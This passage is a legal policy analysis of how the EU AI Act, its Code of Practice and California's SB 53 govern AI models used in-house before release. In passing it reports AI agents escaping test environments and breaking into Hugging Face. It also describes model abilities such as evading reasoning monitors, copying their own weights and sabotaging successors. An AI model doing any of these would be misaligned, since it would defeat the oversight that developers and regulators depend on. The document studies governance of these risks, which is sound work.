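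Research on a model organism shouldn't count as commercial just because the findings will help the company sell safer products, which is the strongest argument against the exemption. Almost any research at a company might eventually help its products, so the benefit is too remote. It also shouldn't matter that the model organism began as a copy of a commercial model, so long as the company retrained the copy only for the experiment. The exemption is fairly secure while the model stays in the laboratory, but it becomes doubtful if the researchers publish the model alongside their paper, as is common in the field. *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms* (2025) argues that publication may void the exemption and bring duties and legal liability.

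Whether the exemption covers interpretability research, the study of how a model works internally, depends on which model the researchers examine. OpenAI trained models similar in design to GPT-2, a largely outdated model, and forced most of their weights to zero to make the computations easier to disentangle. Models like these exist only for study, so Article 2(6) fits them well. Pistillo notes that such research often has no immediate use for products, so the exemption looks fairly secure here too, even though the findings may later improve the company's training methods.

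Researchers also examine commercial models, which Article 2(6) does not cover because their developers did not build them solely for science. The developer would instead claim the exemption in Article 2(8), on the ground that the study is research on a model not yet in use. That argument works until staff or customers start using the model for other tasks. From then on, the Act may apply to the model because of those tasks, regardless of the study.

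If all staff use a coding agent, the developer would probably claim the Article 2(8) exemption and describe the rollout as a test, since employees report faults and engineers fix them. The counterargument is that employees also use the agent to do their jobs, so the company has already put it into service for its own use. Collecting feedback during a year of daily work does not make that work testing.

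A short pilot could still count as testing if a few engineers try the agent on sample tasks before the company decides whether to adopt it. Article 2(6) does not cover the agent once accountants and lawyers use it too. The exception in Article 3(63) does not apply either, for the same reason, if it requires research to be the model's sole purpose. No research exclusion applies to the agent, and this is the most settled of the five cases.

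A system that designs training runs for the next commercial model is closest to the hypothetical company's situation. The developer might claim Article 2(6), since its engineers form hypotheses, run experiments and would call the work research. But the work is meant to produce a product. Kwon and Casper conclude that speeding up commercial model development should not qualify, and Pistillo's test of purpose gives the same result. REACH describes product-oriented research as a kind of "scientific development", so good scientific method does not make the work exempt. The developer would have a real argument only if a court adopted the GDPR's broad notion of science.

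Article 2(8) exempts the developer's work on its next model, which is not yet in use, but it no longer exempts the AI system that designs the training runs, because that system is already in service.

The developer's best argument relies on Article 3(63). The model inside the system does research and development, the company has never released it, and the article does not require the research to be scientific. The Commission could reply that the model was placed on the market when the in-house system entered service. It could add that the exception does not apply if the same model also maintains current products or answers staff questions. The hypothetical company's staff use the model mainly, but not solely, for work on its successor, so the dates given earlier probably still apply. However, the sole-purpose condition comes from a recital. A developer that used a model only for research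 would have a respectable case, and the Court of Justice could decide it either way.

The last case is an unreleased model in a security evaluation. Testers ask it to break into computers on a simulated network to learn how dangerous its hacking skills are. The developer would claim the exemption in Article 2(8), because this is testing before release. If nobody yet uses the model for work and the network has no outside connection, the claim is strong and fairly settled.

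The case for exemption under Article 2(8) is weaker if staff already use the model. If they began using it in April, a June evaluation comes after deployment, even if the public launch is planned for September. Article 2(8) also excludes testing in real-world conditions, which Article 3(57) defines as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulated environment. A test on live servers seems to meet the requirement that testing take place outside a laboratory or simulation. But breaking into a stranger's computer is almost certainly not a coding model's intended purpose, and testers who believe their network is isolated do not intend to test in real-world conditions.

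The boundary is also open to abuse. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* lists simulated environments supplemented with live data as one possible way around the Act. The EU's inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic has raised the unsettled question of whether the law covers models that escape a test (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). Even if a developer lost the protection of Article 2(8), the Commission would still have to show that the model was on the Union market before it could enforce the duties for models.

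## EU duties before release, and for models never released

The EU AI Act can cover a developer but impose few duties on it. This could happen if, for instance, the Act covers the developer's in-house coding agent, which is probably not high-risk, but not the model inside it. Pistillo warns against confusing the question of whether the Act covers an in-house model with the question of what the provider of a covered model must do before public release. The answer to the second question depends on the duties for models in Articles 52, 53 and 55. Some of these duties start before training does, but the most informative document, a detailed report on the model, is tied to placing the model on the market.

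### What the Act requires

A provider's first duty is to notify the European Commission within two weeks after a model meets the condition for systemic risk, or after it becomes known that the model will meet it (Article 52, the Commission's consolidated text). Companies reserve computing power well ahead, so they usually know early whether a model will meet the condition. Under the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), providers should therefore estimate the total computation before the main training run. If the estimate exceeds 10^25 operations, the two weeks start then.

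The notification must give the estimate to two significant figures and explain how the company reached it, but it need not describe the model's abilities or planned uses. It may include arguments that the model poses no systemic risk, but the provider's duties continue while the Commission considers them. The Commission doesn't accept safeguards as grounds for such an argument, because a model that needs safeguards still has risks to manage. The Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk, subject to trade secret protection, so the public could in principle learn of an in-house model from the list.

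Article 53 applies to every provider of a general-purpose model. The provider must keep technical documentation ready for the AI Office, inform companies that build the model into their own systems, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. With an in-house model, there are no outside companies to inform. But if EU law treats the model as placed on the market once staff in the EU use it, the developer must still publish the training data summary, even though it may never have announced the model. The guidelines require the summary for all models placed on the market and make no exception for in-house ones.

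Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must test their models, including by adversarial testing, protect the models and their physical infrastructure against cyberattack, and report serious incidents. The broadest duty is to assess and reduce systemic risks at Union level that may stem from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of the model. This duty therefore covers systemic risks that arise during development, even if no customer ever uses the model.

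### When the duties begin

The European Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin at the start of the large pre-training run, which gives the model its general abilities, and not with the smaller experimental runs before it. Anything the developer does to the model afterwards, such as fine-tuning, is part of the same lifecycle and does not create a new model. In variant A of the hypothetical case, the version that staff use in February and the version that customers get in September are therefore the same model, and under the Commission's guidelines risk assessment must run continuously through both periods.

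This is hard to reconcile with Article 2(8), which exempts development work before a model is placed on the market. The Act also defines a model's provider as someone who places it on the market, so strictly speaking a model has no provider before then. One way to resolve this is to read the duties as taking effect at placement but covering the earlier development. A developer that did no testing during training would then be in breach only from launch, when it could not show that it had managed the risks along the whole lifecycle. The other way is to read "provider" as including a company that intends to place the model on the market.

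The second reading is clearly better for notification, because the deadline in Article 52 starts to run when a company learns that its model *will* meet the condition. The Commission also expects notice from companies that are training a model "with a view to" placing it on the market. It is less clear which reading is better for the duties in Article 55. The choice makes little practical difference in variant A, because the Commission can ask for the records after launch, but it could matter a great deal for a model that never launches.

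### Who has signed the Code of Practice

Article 55 is short, and most of the detail is in the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues drafted the chapter as chairs and vice-chairs of expert working groups. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed it. Signing is voluntary, and following the Code does not conclusively prove compliance with the Act. If a company signs, however, the Commission focuses on whether the company follows the Code, and may reduce a fine in light of the steps the company has taken under the Code.

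PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that Meta refused to sign the Code of Practice. Meta has the same legal duties as signatories, but under Article 55 a company outside the Code must show "alternative adequate means of compliance". The European Commission suggests a gap analysis comparing the company's own measures with the Code's. It also warns that non-signatories may get more requests for information and for access to their models throughout the lifecycle, because the AI Office will know less about how they work.

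### Assessment before and after release

A signatory first writes a framework, a general account of how it assesses and limits systemic risk. The framework must take into account the models that the company is developing, selling "and/or using". The company must approve the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before placing the model on the market, then give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days.

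Measure 1.2 of the Code of Practice sets two levels of assessment. Throughout the model's lifecycle, the company runs lighter evaluations, which can be automated, at trigger points that it chooses and justifies in its framework. A trigger point might be a certain amount of training computation, a new group of users or access to new tools. The company must also carry out a full assessment at least before it places the model on the market, and again when something undermines the case for the model's safety. In the full assessment, it identifies and analyses the risks, decides whether they are acceptable and, if they are not, adds safeguards and starts again. It normally has to bring in independent evaluators. Once the model is on the market, the company also monitors how it behaves in use.

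The Code covers in-house use. Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may proceed with the "development", marketing or "use" of a model only if it finds the systemic risks acceptable, and the glossary defines use to include the signatory's own. "Model" generally covers the most advanced versions and those with few or no safeguards, so it includes the helpful-only versions that researchers work with. But companies have considerable room for judgement because they set their own risk tiers. Kwon and Casper point out that a developer could describe its internal environment as low-risk and apply weaker safeguards there.

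The Code lists the ability to automate AI research and development among the potential sources of systemic risk, so a signatory must consider that ability when identifying its model's risks. The Code treats loss of control more strictly, as one of four risks that every signatory must assess, and says it may emerge from a model "autonomously creating or improving AI models". Pistillo notes that if the Act covers in-house models, their developers would have to evaluate them for the ability to automate AI research and development. The evaluation would then cover the models that pose the risk, since developers use in-house models for their AI research.

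### Security before release

The Code of Practice's security measures suit in-house models better than most of its other provisions do, because a thief would want an unreleased model's weights. Signatories must protect a model until they publish its weights or securely delete them. The only exemption, for models less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download, would rarely help a frontier developer.

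The protection must at least guard against insiders and outside groups without state backing. The Code describes such a group as roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the attack. The minimum does not include state attackers, although a company must also consider other threats it expects. Insiders include AI models, which might copy their own weights out or sabotage training.

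The Code lists specific steps for protecting unreleased weights. The company keeps a register of every device and location that stores the weights, encrypts them in storage and transit, and sets alerts for copying to unmanaged devices. It limits who can access the weights and reviews that access at least every six months. It also checks the backgrounds of staff who might get access and isolates running models in sandboxes. A company can substitute other measures that achieve the same aims, and it can phase in the protections as the model becomes more capable.

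### The model report

The AI Office learns most from the Safety and Security Model Report, which is due by the time the company places the model on the market. The company can send the full report up to 15 business days late if it supplies an interim report straight away and the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith. The full report contains the company's detailed reasons for finding the risks acceptable and the evaluation results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

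Two measures in the Code of Practice cover the use of AI to build AI. Under Measure 7.1, the company reports how it has used the model and expects to use it, including in "the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models". Under Measure 7.3, it outlines how it intends to develop the model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI systems, and how its more advanced models may differ from the current ones. A report on a released model could therefore give the AI Office its first information about an unreleased one.

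Companies send all of this to the AI Office and publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk.

Under Measure 7.6, a company must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for the model's safety. Further training, new tools or a material change in use could each be grounds. The company must also send an update at least every six months for each of its most capable models on the market, unless the model hasn't changed or a more capable one will replace it within a month.

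Kwon and Casper see a weakness in letting the company judge which changes are material. An in-house model may get a new tool one week and some extra training the next, and the company can call each change minor even if together they make the model much more capable. The six-month update limits this problem for models on the market. The Code also sets a looser deadline for changes that stay in-house. The company must finish any required update before releasing a deliberate change to customers, but for other changes that require an update, it only has to act within "a reasonable amount of time".

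### The timeline for variant A

Suppose the hypothetical company has signed the Code and has no earlier framework. It settles its computing budget on 3 August 2026 and starts the large pre-training run on 1 September 2026. As before, internal use begins on 1 February 2027 and the release is on 1 September 2027. The table gives the latest date for each step, first on the view that only the release places the model on the market, then on the view that the first use in Dublin does.

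| Step | Release is the placement | First use in Dublin is the placement |
|---|---|---|
| Notify the Commission | 17 August 2026 | 17 August 2026 |
| Start lifecycle assessment | 1 September 2026 | 1 September 2026 |
| Approve the framework | 14 September 2026 | 14 September 2026 |
| Finish the full risk assessment | Before 1 September 2027 | Before 1 February 2027 |
| Send the model report | 1 September 2027 | 1 February 2027 |
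| Send the first six-month update | 1 March 2028 | 1 August 2027 |

The early steps are the same in both columns, so the AI Office would know by mid-August 2026 that a very large model was coming. The columns differ in when it would learn what the model can do. In the first column, staff use the model for seven months before the AI Office gets any report on it.

The Code of Practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. In the second column, the company would therefore have to give its evaluators, including the independent ones, access by early January, before its Dublin engineers could start work. The September release would probably require another update, because serving millions of customers is a material change in use. No frontier developer is publicly known to plan its internal rollouts around a model report.

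### What disappears in variant B

In variant B, the model is never released. If its first use in Dublin counts as placement on the market, the model report is still due on 1 February 2027. The only change is that the report needs no update for a launch.

If only a release counts, or if the company keeps the model away from its European staff, the company does not have to produce the full assessment, the model report, its updates or the public summary of training data. Whether it has to notify the Commission depends on its plans when it began training. A company that intended to release the model, and changed its mind after seeing what it could do, would already have notified the Commission. One that planned from the start to keep the model in-house could argue that it was never going to be a provider and so did not have to notify.

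Kwon and Casper conclude that for internal-only models, European regulators mainly receive the high-level framework and reports of serious incidents, because the detailed model report depends on market placement. This is too pessimistic about the law where staff in the EU use the model. Kwon and Casper accept that Recital 97 treats most such models as placed on the market, and the Code adopts the Act's definitions, so that use should trigger the model report too. Their conclusion may well be right about what companies will send, because a developer that prefers a narrow reading of market placement can choose not to file, and the AI Office might not know that a report was missing.

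If the company also sells other models in Europe, its duties for those models partly remedy this. Its framework must cover the models it uses and estimate when it will have one that exceeds the highest risk tier it has reached so far. The wording refers to having such a model, not releasing it. The company's reports on its released models must also mention plans to use other AI systems in their development. An attentive official could infer from these documents that the company was using a stronger model internally, but not how dangerous it was.

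### The Commission's powers

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to request information, evaluate models itself, require a provider to reduce risks or recall a model from the market, and impose fines. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release and that refusing an information request is itself punishable. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

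Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the maximum for companies with a turnover above €500 million, which includes the largest developers. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

Restricting market access is a severe penalty for a product, but it has much less effect on a model with no customers. The Commission might force the hypothetical company to cut off its Dublin office's access to the model, but the San Francisco staff would keep using it. An order to strengthen security or monitoring would be more useful, as would a fine.

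Information requests are probably the most valuable of these powers for in-house models. Kwon and Casper object that regulators must already know what to ask for, and from whom. Knowing whom to ask is a small problem in Europe, because the leading developers all sell models there and the AI Office knows who they are. The Office can ask each developer whether it uses a stronger model in-house than the ones it sells. A developer that considers such a model outside the Act may refuse to answer, and the Commission would then have to defend its reading of "placing on the market" in court.

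## California's SB 53 and the internal use of models

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) largely avoids the European question about markets because several of its clauses mention "internal use". The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has no exemption for research, and its duties don't depend on where staff work, so the hypothetical company would gain nothing in California by keeping its model away from its Dublin office.

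But SB 53 requires much less than the EU Act. A large developer must publish a general account of how it handles risk from internal use, and send the state confidential summaries of its risk assessments. It does not have to tell the public that a particular in-house model exists.

### Which risks and models count

Most of the duties apply to "large frontier developers", which are frontier developers that meet the $500 million revenue test when their affiliates' revenue is included.

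The duties concern "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a company's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades the control of its developer or user, or, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft or murder.

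This definition covers some dangers of internal use better than others. It clearly covers an in-house agent that escapes and cripples a power grid. It covers an in-house model's sabotage of its successor only if the sabotage could lead to a single incident of the required kind and size. A company that used its internal systems to gain power nobody could check might never cause such an incident, so SB 53 would not require it to assess that danger.

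Because the definition lists development and use separately, a company could argue that testing a model is development rather than internal use. If that argument succeeded, the company would not have to tell the state about its assessments of tests like the one in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. The argument is weak if staff already use the model for their work, but stronger if the model runs only in a test environment. SB 53 requires courts to interpret it liberally in line with its purposes, which weighs against the argument. The clause on internal use also gives a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms" as an example of the risk, and a model that breaks out of a test may be doing that.

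The internal-use duties apply to a model only once its training has used more than 10^26 operations, so they would not apply to a version that the hypothetical company saved during the first third of the training run.

### No transparency report without an outside user

The transparency report is the most informative public document that SB 53 requires about a specific model. A frontier developer must publish one before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. The report must include facts such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the involvement of outside evaluators and the other steps it took under its safety framework. It can include all this in its system card, the report that developers usually issue when they launch a model.

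Under SB 53, to "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party, so in-house use never triggers a transparency report, however long it lasts. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in its bill analysis, *SB 53* (2025), that these reports cover only released models, while the most serious risks may emerge well before deployment.

SB 53 does not define "third party", but a court would probably treat employees across a corporate group as insiders. Read literally, the law could count giving a model to engineers at an Irish subsidiary as deployment, because the subsidiary is legally separate from its American parent. That reading would leave "internal use" with little meaning for any company organised as a group. Contractors who work on the developer's own code should also count as insiders.

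### What the framework must cover

A large frontier developer must write, publish, implement and comply with a "frontier AI framework", which describes how it manages catastrophic risk. Of the ten topics that the framework has to address, these bear most directly on in-house models:

- assessing and managing catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk of a model circumventing oversight (section 22757.12(a)(10));
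- reviewing assessments and safeguards as part of the decision to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally" ((a)(4));
- securing unreleased model weights against theft or tampering by insiders and outsiders ((a)(7)).

The framework only has to describe the company's approach, and SB 53 doesn't prescribe any test, safeguard or acceptable level of risk. According to the Assembly committee, developers must simply explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. The statute's wording makes it difficult for a company to say that it doesn't assess internal use at all, even though "whether" suggests that it could, because the company must describe how it approaches the assessment. But a minimal approach, such as an annual discussion among managers, might be enough.

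A company can face a penalty for not following its published framework, which gives cautious lawyers a reason to promise little. The company can also change the framework, but it must publish any material change and a justification within 30 days. It could therefore loosen its rules on internal use and tell the public up to a month later.

SB 53 does not define "extensively" either. The word could refer to the number of users, the amount of computation, the share of the company's work that the model does, or the model's permissions. A model's use can be high on one of these measures and low on another. Suppose 2,000 employees use a model to tidy up their emails, while ten researchers let it edit security code and start training runs overnight. The email use is more extensive in ordinary English, but much more could go wrong with the researchers' use. Given the purpose of the law, permissions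 and autonomy should count at least as much as the number of users.

The timing of the review is also unclear. Companies often widen access in stages, and may never make a single decision to use a model extensively. A developer can solve this by naming a trigger in its framework, such as the first time an agent can change important code without a person's approval. Otherwise, the state would have to persuade a court that use had become extensive at some stage of the rollout. The timing is easy to settle for the hypothetical company, which should complete the review before 1 February 2027, when staff in two offices start using the model for core work.

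The word "extensively" limits only the review clause, so the framework must also describe how the company assesses and manages risk from light internal use.

### The summary for the state

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of "any assessment" it has of catastrophic risk from internal use of its frontier models. The summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it described these summaries as covering "internally-deployed models". The statute does not limit the summaries to unreleased models, so they should also cover released models that staff use.

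Read literally, the clause covers assessments that a company has made and does not require it to make any. The opposing argument is that a three-month schedule makes little sense unless there is regularly something to report. The Assembly committee's explanation, that serious risks may emerge before deployment, also suggests that legislators expected companies to make assessments. Even if they did, a court would probably want clearer wording before penalising a company for not making one.

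The duty to follow the framework closes part of this gap. Suppose a company promises in its framework to assess each new model before giving it wide internal access. If the company skips the assessment, it breaches its framework, and if it does the assessment but sends no summary, it breaches the reporting duty. But if the company promises assessments only "where appropriate", it could decide that none was appropriate and send nothing, arguably without breaching either duty. How much the state learns therefore depends heavily on how the company words its framework.

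The company can also replace the default three-month schedule with its own. It must tell Cal OES in writing but does not need the agency's approval, so the only limit is that the schedule be reasonable. A six-month schedule might pass, but an annual one would be hard to defend because many models would reach customers before the state had heard about their internal use. Even three months can be too slow, since Anthropic's staff had Claude Mythos Preview for only six weeks before the company announced it.

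SB 53 specifies what a transparency report must contain but doesn't do the same for the internal-use summary, which apparently doesn't have to name the model. The law also doesn't give Cal OES the power to demand the assessment behind a summary. If a summary is vague, an official can ask for more detail, but the company can decline.

### How internal use entered the bill

In 2024, the legislature passed SB 1047, a stricter bill by Senator Scott Wiener. It would have required developers to have safety protocols, including a way to shut a model down, before they began training. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and convened a group of experts, who published their recommendations in June 2025.

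*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) gave the main argument for covering internal use. In a passage that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes, the report warns that sufficiently capable systems may learn to deceive people and circumvent oversight. It concludes that oversight matters for internal testing as well as for what a system produces for outsiders, and notes that policies on internal deployment are common for other high-risk technologies. SB 53 uses almost the same phrase about circumventing oversight mechanisms.

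In July 2025, Senator Scott Wiener announced that he was expanding his bill SB 53 into a transparency law based on the experts' work (*Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). At one stage, the bill would have made companies publish risk assessments for models that they used internally. Legislators replaced that requirement with the confidential summaries before the final votes in September. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and dropped a requirement for annual independent audits of whether companies followed their own safety protocols. The audits were to start only in 2030 so that the young auditing industry had time to grow, according to an earlier analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

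The committee lists the move to confidential summaries among the changes that answered opponents' concerns. But the reason given in the statute is that the assessments may contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That is a good reason to withhold technical details, but a weaker one to withhold how many assessments a company made, or whether it made any.

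### When an outside firm uses an unreleased model

A November 2026 case shows how hard it can be to apply SB 53's exception for access whose "primary purpose" is to develop or evaluate the model. *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (The Quantum Insider, 2026) reported that the startup Physical Superintelligence had proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in quantum computing theory. The startup's research system ran on a non-public Anthropic model.

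Physical Superintelligence, a third party, used the model. Whether the exception applies depends on the purpose of the access. Anthropic could argue that it wanted to learn how well the model does research. Unsolved problems are good tests for this because the model cannot have seen the answers in training. One could counter that the work produced a theorem about quantum computers, not a finding about the model. The startup also ran the model inside its own research system, much as a customer would. Building that system would not count as "developing" the model.

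The exception seems to depend on the developer's purpose, because it refers to the purpose of "making" the model available. But a developer could always claim that it wanted feedback, so a court would have to look at the arrangement itself, including whether the partner had to report on the model's performance, whether it paid, and whether it could keep using the model after the evaluation ended. The reported facts look more like deployment than evaluation, but an agreement centred on testing could reverse that conclusion.

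Even if this counted as deployment, Anthropic did not necessarily break the law. SB 53 requires a transparency report for a deployed model but does not require public access to the model, so a company can publish the report and still restrict use to a few partners.

Early access could change when the public learns about the hypothetical company's model. If the company let a startup use the model for the startup's own research from 1 June 2027, the transparency report would be due by that day instead of 1 September. In variant B, where the company never releases the model generally, one such partner would be enough to require a public report.

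### Who can read the documents

Companies file their internal-use summaries through a secure online portal, according to the California Cybersecurity Integration Center's page on SB 53 reporting, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) must give access only to people with a specific need to know, and the summaries are exempt from California's public records law.

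These rules are stricter than those for reports of critical safety incidents. SB 53 expressly allows Cal OES and the Attorney General to share incident reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but that provision doesn't mention internal-use summaries. From 2027, Cal OES must also produce an annual report with anonymised information about incidents. The report doesn't have to cover the summaries, so legislators may not even learn how many the state received.

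SB 53's redaction rules apply to documents that companies publish, such as the framework and the transparency report. A company can remove information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. SB 53 contains no similar right to redact the summaries sent to Cal OES, but a company decides what to include in a summary, so it has little need for one.

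### False statements and penalties

SB 53 prohibits a frontier developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. It also prohibits a large developer from making such statements about whether it follows its framework. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt.

SB 53's prohibition on materially misleading statements covers in-house models, and it applies to blog posts and interviews as well as official filings. It does not require a company to reveal that it has an in-house model, but a partial disclosure is riskier than silence. For example, it would probably be materially misleading for a company to announce that none of its models could carry out a major cyberattack alone while its staff were using an unreleased model that could.

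A large developer can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it breaks this rule, fails to publish or send a required document, fails to report a critical safety incident or does not follow its framework. Smaller frontier developers must also publish transparency reports, but the penalty clause does not mention them.

Suppose a company with $20 billion in revenue makes assessments each quarter but sends no internal-use summaries for a year. If each missing summary counts as one violation, the maximum penalty is $4 million, or 0.02% of its revenue. Under the EU Act, the maximum fine for a company with €20 billion in turnover is €600 million. Bad publicity would probably worry the company more than California's penalty, but the public can't easily discover that a confidential document is missing.

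Only the Attorney General can sue for these penalties, but the summaries go to Cal OES. The Attorney General's staff may well have a "specific need to know" when they investigate a company, but they first need a reason to investigate. Cal OES could alert them to a missing filing, as could an employee protected by SB 53's whistleblower rules. Neither is likely to notice every summary that omits an inconvenient finding.

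### The calendar for the test case

Suppose the hypothetical company's revenue first exceeded $500 million in 2026. It becomes a large frontier developer on 1 January 2027 and needs a framework from that day, because SB 53 has no grace period. The statute does not specify when the three-month schedule starts, so the periods in the table run from the first day of internal use. The table also assumes the company makes at least one assessment in each period.

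| Date | Step | Variant A: release on 1 September | Variant B: no release | Who can read the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | Publish the framework | Yes | Yes | The public |
| Before 1 February 2027 | Review assessments and safeguards before extensive internal use | Yes | Yes | The company |
| 1 May 2027 | Send the first internal-use summary | Yes | Yes | Cal OES |
| 1 August 2027 | Send the second summary | Yes | Yes | Cal OES |
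| 1 September 2027 | Publish the transparency report | Yes | No | The public |
| 1 November 2027 | Send the third summary | Yes | Yes | Cal OES |
| 1 January 2028 | Complete the yearly review of the framework | Yes | Yes | The public, if the framework changes materially |

In variant A, Cal OES receives two summaries before the release. It would receive one, on 1 August, on a six-month schedule and none on an annual schedule. The summaries continue after the release as long as staff use the model and the company assesses the risk.

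In variant B, the company's duties to Cal OES are the same, but the public never gets a report on the model. The framework describes the company's general approach and need not mention this model. California still does better than the EU in one respect, because the duty to send summaries would apply even if the company gave its European staff no access to the model.

### What two companies' frameworks say

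OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is its framework under SB 53 and the public summary of its framework under the EU's Code of Practice. The framework's processes for assessing and reducing risk apply to the models OpenAI has released. They apply to in-house use only "in some cases", and only for the risk that a model gets around oversight.

The scope of OpenAI's framework is narrower than the topic in SB 53. The statute refers to all catastrophic risk from internal use and gives circumvention of oversight as one example, while OpenAI limits its internal assessments to some cases of that example. An employee who used an unfiltered in-house model to help design a biological weapon would create a catastrophic risk even if the model never circumvented oversight. OpenAI's security controls might catch this person, but the framework's scope doesn't commit the company to assessing the risk.

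Another passage allows OpenAI to approve a model for "continued development and internal use (where applicable)" if the remaining risk is acceptable. This suggests that OpenAI reviews at least some models before using them internally, but "where applicable" leaves it unclear which ones.

The framework is more specific about loss of control and sets three tiers of capability for it. A model in the second tier can reliably evade several methods of detection, including monitoring of its written reasoning. In the third tier, monitoring cannot reliably show whether the model is evading human control. These abilities matter a great deal for in-house agents because they may have access to the company's own code and computers. OpenAI describes the tiers as exploratory, except for risks related to AI self-improvement.

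Anthropic has published a Frontier Compliance Framework, which covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, and "AI sabotage and loss of control". Covering sabotage is useful for internal deployment because a model used inside the company may have many chances to corrupt its research or its next model. OpenAI's framework has no separate category for sabotage, but its second loss-of-control tier includes the ability to insert subtle flaws that survive expert review.

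Anthropic and OpenAI also each have a safety policy separate from their SB 53 framework. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary, and OpenAI says its Preparedness Framework may go beyond what the law requires. SB 53 penalises a company for breaching its "frontier AI framework", so a promise about internal use may be unenforceable if it appears only in the separate policy. The company still must not mislead people about whether it keeps that promise, because any such claim would be a statement about how it manages catastrophic risk.

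### The first year

Anthropic released its framework on 19 December 2025, less than two weeks before the law took effect. It was the first major AI company to do so, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). OpenAI published its current framework in May 2026.

The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, accused OpenAI in September 2026 of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the group objected to OpenAI releasing GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without assigning them the risk tiers in its framework. OpenAI had instead assessed the GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 models under its Preparedness Framework, which the Midas Project says does not assess loss of control. OpenAI said it was confident that it complied with the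 law.

The accusation is serious, but OpenAI has a partial defence because its framework commits it to using tiers only "where appropriate and practicable" and sets out no tiers for harmful manipulation. This defence is less convincing for loss of control, because OpenAI says in the framework that it currently estimates this risk and reviews the tiers when deciding whether to accept it. If OpenAI did assign tiers, SB 53 required it to summarise the results in its transparency reports. If it assigned none, it may have failed to follow its framework.

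The Midas Project could make this argument because it had a public framework and public system cards to compare. For a model used only in-house, outsiders have the framework but nothing to compare it with.

California has also sued OpenAI over its testing of unreleased models, Johnson (2026) reported on 16 November in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*. Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges, among other things, that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards. Those allegations resemble violations of SB 53, but the statutes named on the complaint's first page are California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. These laws allow the state to ask a court to order changes in how OpenAI tests its models, whereas SB 53's penalty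 clause provides only for monetary penalties. State officials had concluded that the Hugging Face break-in did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting incidents, according to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and colleagues, 2026), a long guide to implementing SB 53, on 10 November 2026. The guide describes the law as a way to gather evidence about AI risks before legislators commit to stricter rules. Companies design and disclose their own safety practices, and government bodies check their claims. It calls SB 53 a first step and recommends that California strengthen its capacity to evaluate models, make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

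For internal use, SB 53 relies much more on trusting companies than on verifying what they report, although "trust but verify" is a fair description of the law's aim. The company writes the framework, carries out the assessment, chooses the schedule and summarises its own findings. Cal OES can read the summary but has little to check it against.

In the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), signed on 18 September, Governor Newsom asked officials to study whether independent organisations should verify the frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that companies must file. He also asked about placing such organisations inside the laboratories of large developers. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced the resulting recommendations on 18 November. They go further, proposing that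 the state set minimum safety standards and require independent testing during training and development as well as deployment. If the legislature adopts them, an outside tester could examine an in-house model directly instead of relying on the company's summary.

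## What New York and Illinois add to the California rules

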